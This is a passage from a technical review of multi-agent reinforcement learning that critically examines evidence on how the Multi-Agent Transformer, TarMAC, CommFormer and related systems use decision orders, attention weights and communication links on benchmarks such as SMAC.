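To compare their design with decentralised methods, Wen and colleagues built MAT-Dec, which keeps the encoder as a critic but replaces the decoder with a separate policy for each agent. The full model had a higher win rate than MAT-Dec on ten of 15 SMAC maps and tied with it at 100 per cent on the other five. The average gap was about 4 percentage points. The table shows results for five of the maps and includes MAPPO, a widely used method in which a central critic trains agents that act independently.

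| SMAC map | Full model | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25m | 100 | 86.9 | 100 |
| 5m vs 6m | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| MMM2 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 |

The comparison measures the effect of the whole decoder, of which the order mask is only one part. In MAT-Dec, an agent's policy receives only its own observation, so it loses its teammates' observations as well as its predecessors' actions. The agent also has no decoder network and learns from a somewhat different training signal. Any of these changes could account for part of the gap.

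The largest gap, on 25m, is also the least informative, because MAPPO won every battle there with agents that act independently. The map therefore doesn't require agents to read a teammate's action, and MAT-Dec's 86.9 per cent must have some other cause. The better evidence comes from 3s5z vs 3s6z, a battle between mixed armies, where both methods with independent agents stayed around 85 per cent. On MMM2, the gap of 2.6 points is smaller than the spread between MAT-Dec's runs.

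An ablation in the same paper comes closer to testing the order itself. One version kept only the encoder and generated all actions at once, another kept only the decoder, and a third replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. The complete model did best in both tasks tested. Wen and colleagues report the results only as learning curves, and two tasks are too few to show how often the order matters.

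### Central execution and the disputed guarantee

The full model needs central execution to pool the observations and to pass each action to the agents that have not yet decided. Amato also points out that the model has no memory. It bases its actions only on the current observations, which is a handicap when the agents need to remember something they can no longer see. A successor, CommFormer, adds a learned mask over the links between agents.

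Amato's other objection is to a claim about training. Wen and colleagues state that their method inherits HAPPO's guarantee of monotonic improvement, under which no update lowers the team's expected reward. For each stored action, their training maximises

$$\min\big(r_m \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_m, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A\big),$$

where $r_m$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, given the encoder's tokens and the earlier actions, and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage of the joint action. The clip removes the incentive to move the ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1, which keeps each update small. In the SMAC experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 or 0.2. Wen and colleagues argue that because each agent's ratio is conditioned on its predecessors' decisions, the team improves just as it would if the agents updated one after another, with no need for any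 agent to wait.

In the September 2026 edition of the introduction, Amato answers that this guarantee "is not proven". HAPPO's proof requires each agent to update under the policies its predecessors have just adopted, and to use its own advantage $A_m$. The Multi-Agent Transformer meets neither requirement, because the stored actions come from the old policies and every agent's update uses the same joint advantage.

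The two sides agree on what the algorithm does. Wen and colleagues themselves mention the first difference, as a way to save time. But it concerns one of the conditions of the theorem they rely on, so Amato is right that the method would need its own proof. Even HAPPO's guarantee holds only when every agent observes the full state, and it covers convergence only to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. In the game with the prize of 100, both agents choosing A and earning 1 is such an equilibrium.

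Zhao and colleagues argue that the shared advantage also does practical harm, because it penalizes early agents for later agents' mistakes. If the first robot takes the right door and the second goes left, both receive −0.75, and training makes "right" less likely for the first robot although it was the better choice. However, this error adds noise to the start of an update without changing its average direction. After the first robot goes right, the joint advantage is +1.25 or −0.75 with equal probability, and the mean of +0.25 equals the first robot's own advantage.

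The noise can still matter. In Zhao and colleagues' game, a single early loss of 100 can make the first agent nearly stop trying B, so it never discovers the 100 it could win. Training also makes 5 to 15 passes over each batch of SMAC data, and the cancellation is exact only at the start of the first pass.

### Learning the order

The chain rule works for any order, so a perfect learner would do equally well with all of them. In practice, the order determines which agents must choose without knowing what the others will do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a key modelling choice because early agents influence later ones. *PMAT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two footballers. If the player with a clear view of the goal first decides to shoot, the teammate with the ball can see that decision and pass. In the opposite order, the player with the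 ball has to guess. Ten agents have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to try at every step, so researchers have built networks that learn to choose one.

In *AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025), the decoder predicts both the current agent's action and which agent should decide next. The program then reorders the encoder's tokens to match. The designer still has to pick the first agent. Training multiplies the probability ratio for the action by the ratio for the choice of the next agent and clips the product, so the same advantage is used to train both choices.

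On HalfCheetah, AOAD-MAT reached an average reward of 13,686, 14 per cent more than the original Multi-Agent Transformer's 11,970. Takayama and Fujita also retuned the original's training settings without changing the order, which alone raised its reward to 12,778. That leaves a gain of 908 points, or 7 per cent, for the learned order, less than the standard deviation of either method over five runs.

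AOAD-MAT and the original both had a median final win rate of 100 per cent on four hard SMAC maps, so Takayama and Fujita compared their average win rates over the best half of the evaluation steps. AOAD-MAT was ahead on three maps, by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and behind on 3s5z vs 3s6z, with 95.3 per cent against 99.2. The paper's text nevertheless describes AOAD-MAT as consistently the best.

Their comparison of orders on HalfCheetah is more informative. Deciding from the rear foot to the front worked better than the reverse, and fixed orders did slightly better than random ones. The learned order did best, pulling ahead after about 80 million steps, around the time the network settled on an order. But when Takayama and Fujita trained the two outputs with separate terms and gave more weight to the order, the network settled on an order and still performed worst, so settling is not enough by itself.

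In PMAT, a system by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, a small network instead scores each agent from its encoded observation. During training, the program fills the order one place at a time, drawing each agent at random with probabilities given by a softmax over the scores of the agents not yet placed. If three agents score 2, 1 and 0, the agent with 2 is drawn first with probability 0.67 and the agent with 1 is then drawn second with probability 0.73, so this order has a probability of 0.49. Drawing at random provides a gradient for training the scores, because every change in a score changes the probabilities. Sorting by score would give no gradient, the same problem as with hard attention. After training, the program sorts the agents from highest score to lowest.

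PMAT won 85.0 per cent of battles on MMM2, compared with 75.0 for the original, and 99.4 per cent on 10m vs 11m, compared with 97.5. In a football counterattack, PMAT scored 0.899 and the original scored 0.780. Hu and colleagues suggest that order matters more when teammates have different abilities, as they do on MMM2 and in football. A version with random orders did worse than PMAT and was unstable in some tasks, so varying the order doesn't explain the gain.

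The size of the gain is less certain. The same original model wins 75.0 per cent of games on MMM2 in this paper, 93.8 per cent in Wen and colleagues' and 100 per cent in Takayama and Fujita's. Differences in training length and settings can evidently change the win rate by more than the ten points that Hu and colleagues gained from a better order.

### Removing the order or the attention

CMAT, by Zhao and colleagues, removes the decision order. Its decoder repeatedly refines a single vector, called the consensus, that represents the team's plan. All agents then choose their actions at the same time, each using its own encoded observation and the consensus. Agents still have to wait, because by default the decoder refines the consensus as many times as there are agents.

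CMAT did better than the Multi-Agent Transformer and PMAT in most of nine tasks from SMAC, robot control and football, based on learning curves over five runs. It was the best in all nine after a further round of training, but this gave it more training than the other methods. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that every method may have performed below its best because they ran eight games in parallel, whereas Wen and colleagues had used 32 for SMAC.

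Their explanation for the improvement is less convincing than the results. They argue that when the first agent chooses B and the second A, the loss makes B less likely only under the current consensus, not under a better one. But the consensus is a fixed function of the observations. In a game with only one observation, it stays the same on every attempt until training changes it, so the loss makes B less likely the next time too. The agents also draw their actions independently given the consensus, so two robots that are still exploring both doors will sometimes split up, whereas with an order mask the second robot can follow the first.

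Other successors keep the decision order but replace the attention layers. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024), from InstaDeep, introduces Multi-Agent Mamba, which uses state-space blocks instead. These update a running summary as they process a sequence, rather than computing a score for every pair of agents. The model matched the Multi-Agent Transformer on several standard benchmarks and scaled better to large teams. Sable, which *Oryx* (2025) describes and adapts to learning from stored data, uses a related mechanism called retention. Sable's computation grows linearly with the number of agents, and it carries its summary from one time step to the next, which gives it the memory that the Multi-Agent Transformer lacks.

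Multi-Agent Mamba performed as well as the Multi-Agent Transformer without computing attention weights over teammates. The Transformer's high win rates therefore don't show that its attention weights were highest for the right teammates. The benefit could come from sharing all observations and deciding in sequence, which both models do.

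## Experiments comparing learned attention with simpler ways of combining teammates

An experiment testing whether learned weights help a team has to replace only the weights and keep the rest of the network. The most direct replacement gives every teammate the same weight, 1/(n−1) in a team of n agents, so the agent still receives information from the same teammates. A comparison with no communication only measures whether teammates' information is useful. Fan and colleagues compared their robot arms with and without communication, but they did not try equal weights. Concatenation keeps all the teammates' information, but it also changes the size of the input.

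### The critic in the Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic

Iqbal and Sha ran an equal-weight comparison in 2019 on their Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic, which uses attention only in the critic. A one-layer network $g_i$ turns agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$ into a token $e_i$. The critic's estimate of that agent's future reward is

$$Q_i(o,a) = f_i(e_i, x_i), \qquad x_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, h(V e_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_q e_i)\cdot(W_k e_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

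Here $f_i$ is a two-layer network, $h$ is a simple nonlinear function and $V$ is the value matrix. The agent's own token goes straight into $f_i$ and stays out of the sum, so the critic can learn to ignore $x_i$ when the teammates don't matter. Four heads each compute such a sum. All agents share the query, key and value matrices, and one loss trains all the critics together:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(o,a) - y_i)^2\big], \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q_i(o',a') - \tau \log \bar\pi_i(a'_i \mid o'_i)\big].$$

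The bars mark slowly updated copies of the critic and policy, which keep the target $y_i$ from changing too fast. The term with $\tau$, set to 0.01, rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

The actor learns from an advantage that compares the chosen action with the agent's average action while its teammates' actions stay the same:

$$A_i = Q_i(o,a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid o_i)\, Q_i\big(o,(a'_i, a_{\setminus i})\big),$$

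where $a_{\setminus i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. If an agent chooses equally between two actions worth 5 and 3, their advantages are +1 and −1. If a teammate's success raises both values by 10, the advantages stay the same, so the agent gets no credit for that success. To compute all the values in one pass, the critic leaves $a_i$ out of the agent's own token and outputs one value per action. The query therefore depends on what the agent observes but not on what it does.

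### Equal weights in three tasks

For the ablation, Iqbal and Sha fixed every attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ at $1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of agents, and left the rest of the system unchanged. They trained each method with six random seeds, gave all methods about the same number of parameters, and tuned the settings once for each underlying algorithm.

In Cooperative Navigation, a standard task, agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. Attention averaged −1.74 per episode and equal weights averaged −1.76, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, so the two tied. A critic that concatenated its inputs, trained with the same underlying algorithm, averaged −2.09.

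In Cooperative Treasure Collection, six hunters pick up coloured treasure and two banks each accept one colour. Equal weights again performed about as well as attention. Iqbal and Sha suggest that a critic gains little from focusing on particular agents here, because the agents share most rewards and each already sees enough to predict them. Agents trained without any information about the others' observations and actions also did surprisingly well, so the task is a weak test of how well a method uses information about teammates.

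The exception was Rover-Tower, where attention did well and equal weights did poorly. In this task, four rovers cannot see their surroundings, but four towers can see the rovers and their destinations. Each episode starts by pairing every rover with a random tower, which can send it one of five signals per step. Each pair loses reward in proportion to the rover's distance from its destination.

The formula suggests why. With eight agents, equal weights give each tower one seventh of every rover's sum, so all four rovers' critics receive the same mixture of towers, whatever the pairing. The concatenating critic did well on this version of the task because it receives each tower's information in a separate part of its input. Rover-Tower therefore shows that the critic must be able to tell the towers apart, but that it can do so without attention.

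### The gain over concatenation in larger teams

In Treasure Collection, the attention critic's advantage over the concatenating critic grew with the team:

| Agents | Improvement in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| 4 | 17 per cent |
| 8 | 98 per cent |
| 12 | 208 per cent |

Iqbal and Sha attribute this to selection, arguing that their critic can learn whom to attend to, while the concatenating critic uses all information indiscriminately. But in their own ablation, with eight agents in this task, equal weights did about as well as attention, so selection cannot account for much of the 98 per cent. The more likely causes are two features that the attention and equal-weight critics have in common: a sum whose length doesn't grow with the team, and parameters shared between the agents' critics. The paper gives no equal-weight results for 4 or 12 agents.

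Rover-Tower, where equal weights already failed with eight agents, provides better evidence for selection in larger teams. As Iqbal and Sha added more pairs, reward per episode held steady with the attention critic but fell with the critic that concatenates its inputs.

### The rover's attention map and the head entropies

In Rover-Tower, the correct target of attention is also known, because the program that draws the pairs records which tower matters to which rover. Iqbal and Sha plotted one rover's attention weights over the four towers and found most of the weight on its partner. When they changed the pairing, the weight moved to the new partner. The weights on the other rovers were always near zero. The critic learned which tower to attend to from the reward alone.

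This map describes only the rover's critic, because the trained rover acts on its partner's signal, which it receives directly from the environment. For the one rover plotted, the weights show that the critic learned to attend to the agent whose observations and actions best predict that rover's reward.

For the other agents, Iqbal and Sha tracked the entropy of each head's weights,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij},$$

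which is 0 when one teammate gets all the weight and highest when all get the same. With seven teammates the maximum is about 1.95 in natural logarithms. A head that puts 0.9 on one teammate and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.50. In Rover-Tower, each rover seemed to rely on a different combination of the four heads, with some overlap. In Treasure Collection, the agents used the heads in similar ways, as one might expect when they share rewards. Entropy measures how concentrated the weights are, whoever receives them. A head that always picked the same useless teammate would score a perfect 0.

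### TarMAC's signatures and rounds

TarMAC, by Das and colleagues, applies attention to messages while the agents act. Each message consists of a 16-number signature, which serves as the key, and a 32-number value. At the next step, each agent combines all the messages, including its own, with the usual attention formula, and the weighted sum $c_i$ goes into its memory $h_i$. The sender never names a recipient. A car might send a signature that suits any car travelling west to east, and cars with a matching query would give the message a high weight.

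The agents can exchange several rounds of messages before they act. After each round, the agent updates its memory to

$$h'_i = \tanh\big(W\,[c_i, h_i]\big),$$

where $[c_i, h_i]$ joins the two vectors, and computes a new signature, value and query from the result. Since every agent hears every other in the first round, further rounds do not extend its reach. They let an agent ask a question that depends on the answers it has already received.

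### Four agents searching for colours

Das and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with maps made from SHAPES, a set of images of coloured shapes. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 patch of cells and its own coordinates, and has to reach a given colour. The team's reward at each step is the share of agents on their goal colour.

In the example, agents 1 and 2 look for red, agent 3 for green and agent 4 for blue. Agent 4 starts on red, and at step 2 agents 1 and 2 both attend to it. Agent 3 has already found green and attends to itself. At step 6, agent 2 passes over blue, and agent 4 switches its attention to agent 2. When agent 1 reaches red at step 8, it and agent 2 both focus on agent 1. By step 21, all four agents are on their goals and attend mainly to themselves.

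Das and colleagues infer that agent 2's signature encoded the colour it was passing over and its value encoded the coordinates, while agent 4's query encoded the colour it wanted. Agent 4 then reached the blue area, which fits this reading. But they did not decode the vectors, and one episode can't show how often the pattern occurs.

### TarMAC without attention

The ablation keeps the messages but averages them, so every agent receives the same vector. The table shows success rates in per cent. One of the tasks is set in House3D, a set of simulated homes, where four agents must find the fireplace using only their own camera views.

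| Task for four agents | No communication | Equal weights | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30 × 30, all find red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, all find red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| SHAPES, 50 × 50, find red, red, green, blue | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| House3D, all find the fireplace | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

When all agents look for red, attention adds nothing, presumably because a message about red is equally useful to all of them. When their goals differ, communication by averaging adds 13.3 points and attention adds another 3.4. Combining the errors of the two results gives this second gain a standard error of 3.3 points, so it remains uncertain after five training runs per method.

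In House3D, all four agents look for the same fireplace, and attention still adds 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. It also shortens the average search from 101.3 steps to 82.5. These results do not fit the idea that attention helps only when agents have different goals.

At a simulated traffic junction with up to 20 cars, CommNet, which weights teammates' messages equally, succeeded in 78.9 per cent of runs. TarMAC succeeded in 84.6 per cent with one round of communication and 97.1 per cent with two. Adding the second round raised the success rate more than switching from CommNet to TarMAC, and those two systems differ in more than their weights. Das and colleagues did not test averaging with two rounds, so the learned weights may explain little of TarMAC's better result. Shrinking each message's value to a single number hardly lowered the success rate.

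A map of the attention weights at the junction shows that cars received the most attention after crossing a first junction and before reaching a second. Das and colleagues consider this sensible, as these cars have the most relevant view for avoiding collisions. They also found that the number of cars with a weight above 0.1 rose with the number of cars on the road, with a rank correlation of 0.49. This count cannot exceed nine, because the weights sum to 1.

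The best-controlled test in the paper uses another system, IC3Net, in which each agent decides whether to send a message and receivers average the messages they get. Das and colleagues replaced the average with TarMAC's attention and kept the rest of the design and training. The agents had to find a stationary prey. The prey has an incentive to stay silent, so the task is not fully cooperative. With ten agents, attention cut the average search from 52.4 steps to 41.7, and a second round of communication cut it to 35.6. With five agents, the search took 13.0 steps with averaging and 12.7 with attention. These results come from three training runs, and the uncertainty for ten agents with attention is almost 6 steps.

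### Independent weights for each message

TarMAC's softmax can cause trouble when some teammates stay silent. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with gates, which decide at each step whether to send a message, and charged the team for each message. TarMAC sometimes performed poorly or failed to train. They replaced the softmax with a separate weight for each message,

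$$\alpha_{ij} = \sigma\big(w\,(q_i\cdot k_j) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$. A message that never arrives gets a weight of 0.

In one task, Secret, one of five agents knows which of 20 actions earns a reward, and the others have to learn it from that agent. The table gives the average return of the four receivers, out of a possible 20. The last two rows show results for two ways of training the gates: REINFORCE, which treats sending as an extra action, and the Gumbel-softmax.

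| Gates | Equal weights | TarMAC | TarMAC-Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| Messages free | 18.1 | 15.7 | 18.1 |
| Messages charged, REINFORCE | 15.5 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Messages charged, Gumbel-softmax | 12.3 | 4.6 | 12.7 |

Vijay and colleagues suspect that the softmax interferes with the gates. Their program replaces a missing message with zeros, so a silent agent has a score of 0 but still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator. Suppose the message with the secret scores 2. Its weight is 0.65 if the other four agents are silent but 0.20 if they all send messages that also score 2, even though the message and the receiver's query are the same. The weight on the secret therefore keeps changing while the gates are still opening and closing at random during training. With $w=1$ and $b=0$, the independent weight would be 0.88 in both cases.

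The results in Secret fit this explanation, since TarMAC does worse than the independent weights only when there are gates. The independent weights also let an agent reduce the weight of every message at once, which a softmax cannot do. But they do not limit the total weight, so the combined vector can grow with the number of senders.

In a search task with ten agents, the ranking was reversed. Without gates, TarMAC succeeded in 81 per cent of episodes, equal weights in 79 per cent and the independent weights in 66 per cent, with very large differences between runs. With Gumbel-softmax gates and a low communication penalty, TarMAC reached 83 per cent and the independent weights 47 per cent. The gated TarMAC did not train at all until the program reused each silent teammate's last message, which also keeps most of the zeros out of the softmax.

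Without gates, equal weights did about as well as either kind of attention. In Secret, this may be because the agents without the secret can learn to send vectors near zero. The average is then roughly the secret-holder's message divided by five, which is enough when all receivers need the same message.

### Attention in both the actor and the critic

Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora built their football system, TAAC, by extending the Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic. In 2025 they tested it with three players per side against the Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic and PPO, a common algorithm that here trained players to act independently. Each method trained for seven days, over more than 100,000 games. Teams trained first against an inactive opponent, then against one that acted at random, and finally against earlier versions of themselves.

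In a league of 5,000 games, TAAC had the highest win rate and rating, with PPO close behind. The Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic did much worse, but it had learned so slowly that it never reached the stages with trained opponents. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora acknowledge that it may have needed more training or better settings.

The narrow lead over PPO doesn't isolate attention either. TAAC adds a penalty, which they call conformity loss, based on the average cosine similarity between the players' attention outputs,

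$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{E_i\cdot E_j}{\|E_i\|\,\|E_j\|},$$

where $E_i$ is what player $i$'s heads produce. This encourages the players to take different roles. There was no version with equal weights and none without the penalty. Pooling observations also adds little information in this game, because every player already sees the relative positions of all the others, the ball and both goals.

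The paper's measures of teamwork are also hard to interpret. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora chose possession changes within the team as a sign of passing. The Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic had an extremely high number of these changes, but video showed all its players crowding around the ball.

### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, compared attention with averaging on three SMAC maps. Their agents exchange vectors only with neighbours, over one or more rounds per step, and train without a central critic. On 6h vs 8z, attention did better whatever the number of rounds. On MMM2 and 10m vs 11m, attention did better with one round, but averaging caught up once the number of rounds reached half the team size.

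Further rounds of communication may compensate for equal weights because an agent can process what it has received before passing it on. However, attention had its most consistent advantage on 6h vs 8z, where the team is six identical units, rather than on MMM2, where the army is mixed. The differences that matter may be in what teammates see or where they stand. Shaik and colleagues present this comparison only as learning curves.

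Attention can also speed up learning without improving the final result. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which operators set train fares. Each operator's network uses attention to combine information about many train services into one vector. When equal weights replaced the learned attention weights, the operators learned more slowly but eventually earned similar revenue. Two earlier layers, which pass information between related services, apparently learned to compensate. The comparison used three training runs, and the operators compete as well as cooperate.

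The same experiments included the Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic, which earned 31,254 in the smaller market. Setting prices at random earned 30,961, and MATD3, a successor to MADDPG whose critics concatenate their inputs, earned 37,028. All methods ran with default settings, whereas Iqbal and Sha had tuned theirs. The underlying learning algorithms also differ, so this result, like TAAC's success, can't be attributed to attention alone.

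Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, compared four ways of combining the same tokens. In the task, six agents repeatedly choose whether to claim a resource. A lone claimer gets all of it, several claimers waste part of it, and if no one claims it, it goes to the poorest agent. The team must keep a selfish agent from taking more than its share without wasting the resource. The measure is the selfish agent's income relative to a fair share, from 1 (fair) to 6 (it took everything).

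| How the policy combines the tokens | Selfish agent's share |
|---|---|
| Average of the tokens | 1.78 |
| Average after a learned transformation | 1.75 |
| Recurrent network | 1.56 |
| Attention | 1.37 |

Attention's lead over averaging is partly due to training, because the two averaging versions had less of it. With the same reduced training, attention scored 1.57, which halves its lead. The recurrent network beat attention under reduced training. Savcı credits adaptively combining responses to the others' behaviour more than attention itself, whose main benefit was stability. When a conflict wasted 90 per cent of the resource, attention scored 1.16 with a spread of 0.20 across runs, and the recurrent network scored 1.99 with a spread of 1.50.

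How well equal weights work also depends on how the program processes messages before adding them. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three methods without attention. Passing each message through a small network and then adding the results worked substantially better than averaging the messages first or concatenating them in a fixed order. Messages of +1 and −1 cancel in an average, but if a network first writes positive numbers into one entry and the size of negative numbers into another, the sum is (1, 1), which keeps the information from both. An attention system may therefore beat a plain average because of this kind of processing rather than its learned weights. Iqbal and Sha's ablation avoids this problem because it applies $V$ and $h$ to each token before averaging.

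Making attention weights more unequal is not enough to improve a team. *STAIRS-Former* (2026), which studies learning from recorded SMAC battles, found that earlier transformer models spread their attention almost evenly. It tried to correct this by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5, for example, would turn weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. This sharpening performed worse than the paper's own design, and performance fell when the temperature was too low. Under strong sharpening, the model attended almost entirely to the token that summarised its own past.

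### When selection pays

With equal weights, a sender can still make its message count for more by sending a larger vector, or contribute nothing by sending zeros, but either choice applies to every reader. Attention weights depend on both the reader and the sender, so they have an advantage over averaging when two agents need information from different teammates at the same moment. This happens in Rover-Tower and in the search for three colours, but not in Secret, where averaging was sufficient.

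Equal weights can work even when readers need different teammates, if each tower writes to its own part of a long vector and each rover's network learns which part to use. This is harder to learn than putting weight on the right tower, especially in a large team. Attention should therefore help most when training is short, message rounds are few or the team is large. The railway market, the SMAC maps with one round and the search with ten agents each fit one of these conditions, though House3D and 6h vs 8z show that readers' needs do not fully explain the results.

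Reward comparisons don't show which teammates a successful agent used. If attention and equal weights earn the same reward, the learned weights may be nearly equal, or they may be sharply focused in a task where focus makes no difference. If attention earns more, its weights may favor the right teammate or only exclude a distracting one. In Vijay and colleagues' experiments, receivers using TarMAC earned 12.0 out of 20 in a version of Secret with three separate pairs, although the team sent no messages. A middling reward in that task is therefore no evidence that receivers read any messages.

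*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing a communication system by removing, delaying, corrupting or restricting its messages. These tests can show whether an agent depends on a particular teammate. They can do this even in tasks like SMAC battles, which, unlike Rover-Tower, don't specify which teammate each agent should attend to.

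## Experiments that cut or randomise the links between agents

A team that plays as well after losing most of its communication links did not need those links, and it may not have needed the rest. To measure what the links contribute, an experiment has to compare the reduced team with one that has every link and one that has none. Their contribution also depends on the task. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) found that on the SMAC map 3s vs 5z, communication helped some agents learn faster but otherwise made little difference. In a predator-and-prey game, agents could solve the task without communication when the penalty was 0.5, but not when it was 0.75.

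### A communication graph learned in training

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective*, present CommFormer, a system that learns the links between agents during training. It takes the encoder and decoder of the Multi-Agent Transformer and adds a mask so that each agent attends only to the agents linked to it. The designer sets the share $S$ of possible links that the team may use. For $N$ agents, the table of possible links has $N^2$ entries, so the team gets $S \times N^2$ links, or $k = S \times N$ per agent.

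With ten agents and a share of 40 per cent, each agent has 4 links and the team has 40 out of a possible 100. Ten of the 100 connect an agent to itself, so a fully connected team has 90 links between different agents. If every agent uses one of its four links on itself, 30 of those 90 remain.

During training, CommFormer keeps a learned number $B_{ij}$ for every possible link. To draw a graph, the program gives agent $i$ the $k$ links with the largest values of

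$$B_{ij} + g_{ij},$$

where $g_{ij}$ is fresh random noise from the Gumbel distribution. With this kind of noise, the draw is equivalent to picking agents one after another with softmax probabilities, which is also how PMAT fills its decision order. If an agent may choose two links out of three and their numbers are 2, 1 and 0, it gets the first link in about 95 per cent of draws, the second in 76 per cent and the third in 30 per cent. Training therefore keeps trying links that currently look poor.

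Finding the best graph exactly would require fully training a network for every candidate, and ten agents with four links each have about $10^{23}$ possible graphs. CommFormer instead alternates between one step that improves the network's parameters under the current graph and one step that improves the numbers $B_{ij}$ under the current parameters, using different games for the two. Hu and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax to get a gradient for $B_{ij}$, as G2ANet does.

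The graph masks the attention scores of missing links. It also adds a learned vector to the tokens before the network computes queries and keys, so the score of a pair also depends on which links exist between them. The order mask still applies in the decoder, where an agent reads only the actions of linked agents that decided before it. If the 40 links in the example were spread at random, about 18 would lead to an earlier agent.

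After training, the program drops the noise and keeps the $k$ largest entries for each agent, so the graph stays the same throughout every battle, whatever the agents observe. Attention weights still change from moment to moment, but only among linked agents, and a link to a soldier that dies is useless for the rest of the battle. On the map 1c3s5z, the graph changed a lot early in training, while later changes involved only one or two links.

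### Results with 40 per cent of the links

Hu and colleagues compared this version with a fully connected CommFormer on 14 SMAC maps. On ten of them, both won every battle. Most of these ties carry little information, because a team that already wins everything cannot show a benefit from more links. On four of the ten maps, MAPPO's agents also won every battle without communicating at all. The other four maps show a difference:

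| SMAC map | 40 per cent of links | All links |
|---|---|---|
| 5m vs 6m | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| 27m vs 30m | 96.9 | 100 |
| 6h vs 8z | 96.9 | 100 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 87.5 | 100 |

A score of 96.9 per cent corresponds to 31 wins in 32 battles, so two of these gaps may each amount to a single test battle. The 12.5-point loss on 3s5z vs 3s6z is harder to dismiss.

The experiment removed 60 per cent of the links but may have removed less than 60 per cent of the information, because an observation can still travel over two links within one decision, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. With four links per agent, two steps can be enough for an observation to reach all nine teammates.

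Three further maps make communication more important, two of them because the soldiers see very little. On those two, 1o2r vs 4r and 1o10b vs 1r, CommFormer won 96.9 per cent of battles with 40 per cent of the links, while QMIX, a method without communication, won about 51 per cent, so a sparse graph can evidently carry useful information. TarMAC won only about 40 per cent even though every agent can read every other agent's messages, so access to all messages does not guarantee good play. Hu and colleagues do not report a score for a fully connected CommFormer on these maps, which would have been the best places to measure how much removing links hurts performance.

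They also varied the share of links between agents. On 1c3s5z, one link per agent was enough to win every battle, while larger teams needed more links to do well. But the largest team tested was on 25m, a map that does not require communication, so the sparse mask may just have made the network harder to train.

### Conflicting scores for the Multi-Agent Transformer

The CommFormer paper reports a win rate of 0 per cent for the Multi-Agent Transformer on 25m, while the Multi-Agent Transformer's own paper reports 100 per cent. The CommFormer paper also gives it lower win rates on 3s5z (74.0 against 100 per cent) and 27m vs 30m (80.2 against 100 per cent).

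A likely reason is that the baseline is MAT-Dec, the variant that replaces the decoder with independent policies. An appendix to the CommFormer paper describes the baseline as having "a fully decentralized actor for each individual agent", which matches MAT-Dec. *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective*, a follow-up by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024), refers to this column's score on 5m vs 6m, 81.3 per cent, as the result without communication. This also fits MAT-Dec but not the full model, whose agents read one another's observations and actions.

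A wrong label does not fully explain the baseline's scores, because MAT-Dec won 86.9 per cent of battles on 25m in the original paper. Across the 14 maps, the baseline in the CommFormer table scores lower than the original MAT-Dec on six and higher on four. The table's scores for MAPPO, HAPPO, QMIX and UPDeT match the original paper to the decimal, so only the baseline's column seems to come from new runs. In the instructions for their code, Hu, Shen and colleagues run SMAC with an algorithm named "commformer_dec", which suggests that CommFormer itself may have had decentralised actors on SMAC. If so, the comparison would be fairer but would provide less evidence about the benefit of reading teammates' actions.

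Because of this conflict, the table cannot show that CommFormer is better than the full Multi-Agent Transformer. Compared with the scores in the Multi-Agent Transformer paper, CommFormer with 40 per cent of the links scores lower on four maps, higher on one and the same on nine. The disputed column does not affect the comparison between 40 per cent and all links.

If the column describes agents that act without communication, it provides the missing baseline. On 3s5z vs 3s6z, the win rate rises from 79.2 per cent without communication to 87.5 with the sparse graph and 100 with every link, so the sparse graph keeps about 40 per cent of the gain. It keeps about two thirds on 5m vs 6m and about five sixths on 27m vs 30m. These shares are rough, since nobody has explained the 0 per cent on 25m.

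### Gates that open and close during a battle

A fixed graph uses the same links in quiet and critical moments. In the follow-up, Hu and colleagues gave every agent a gate, a small network that determines from the agent's current observation whether it receives anything over its links. A closed gate blocks all of the agent's links at once. They settled the graph first, then trained the gates.

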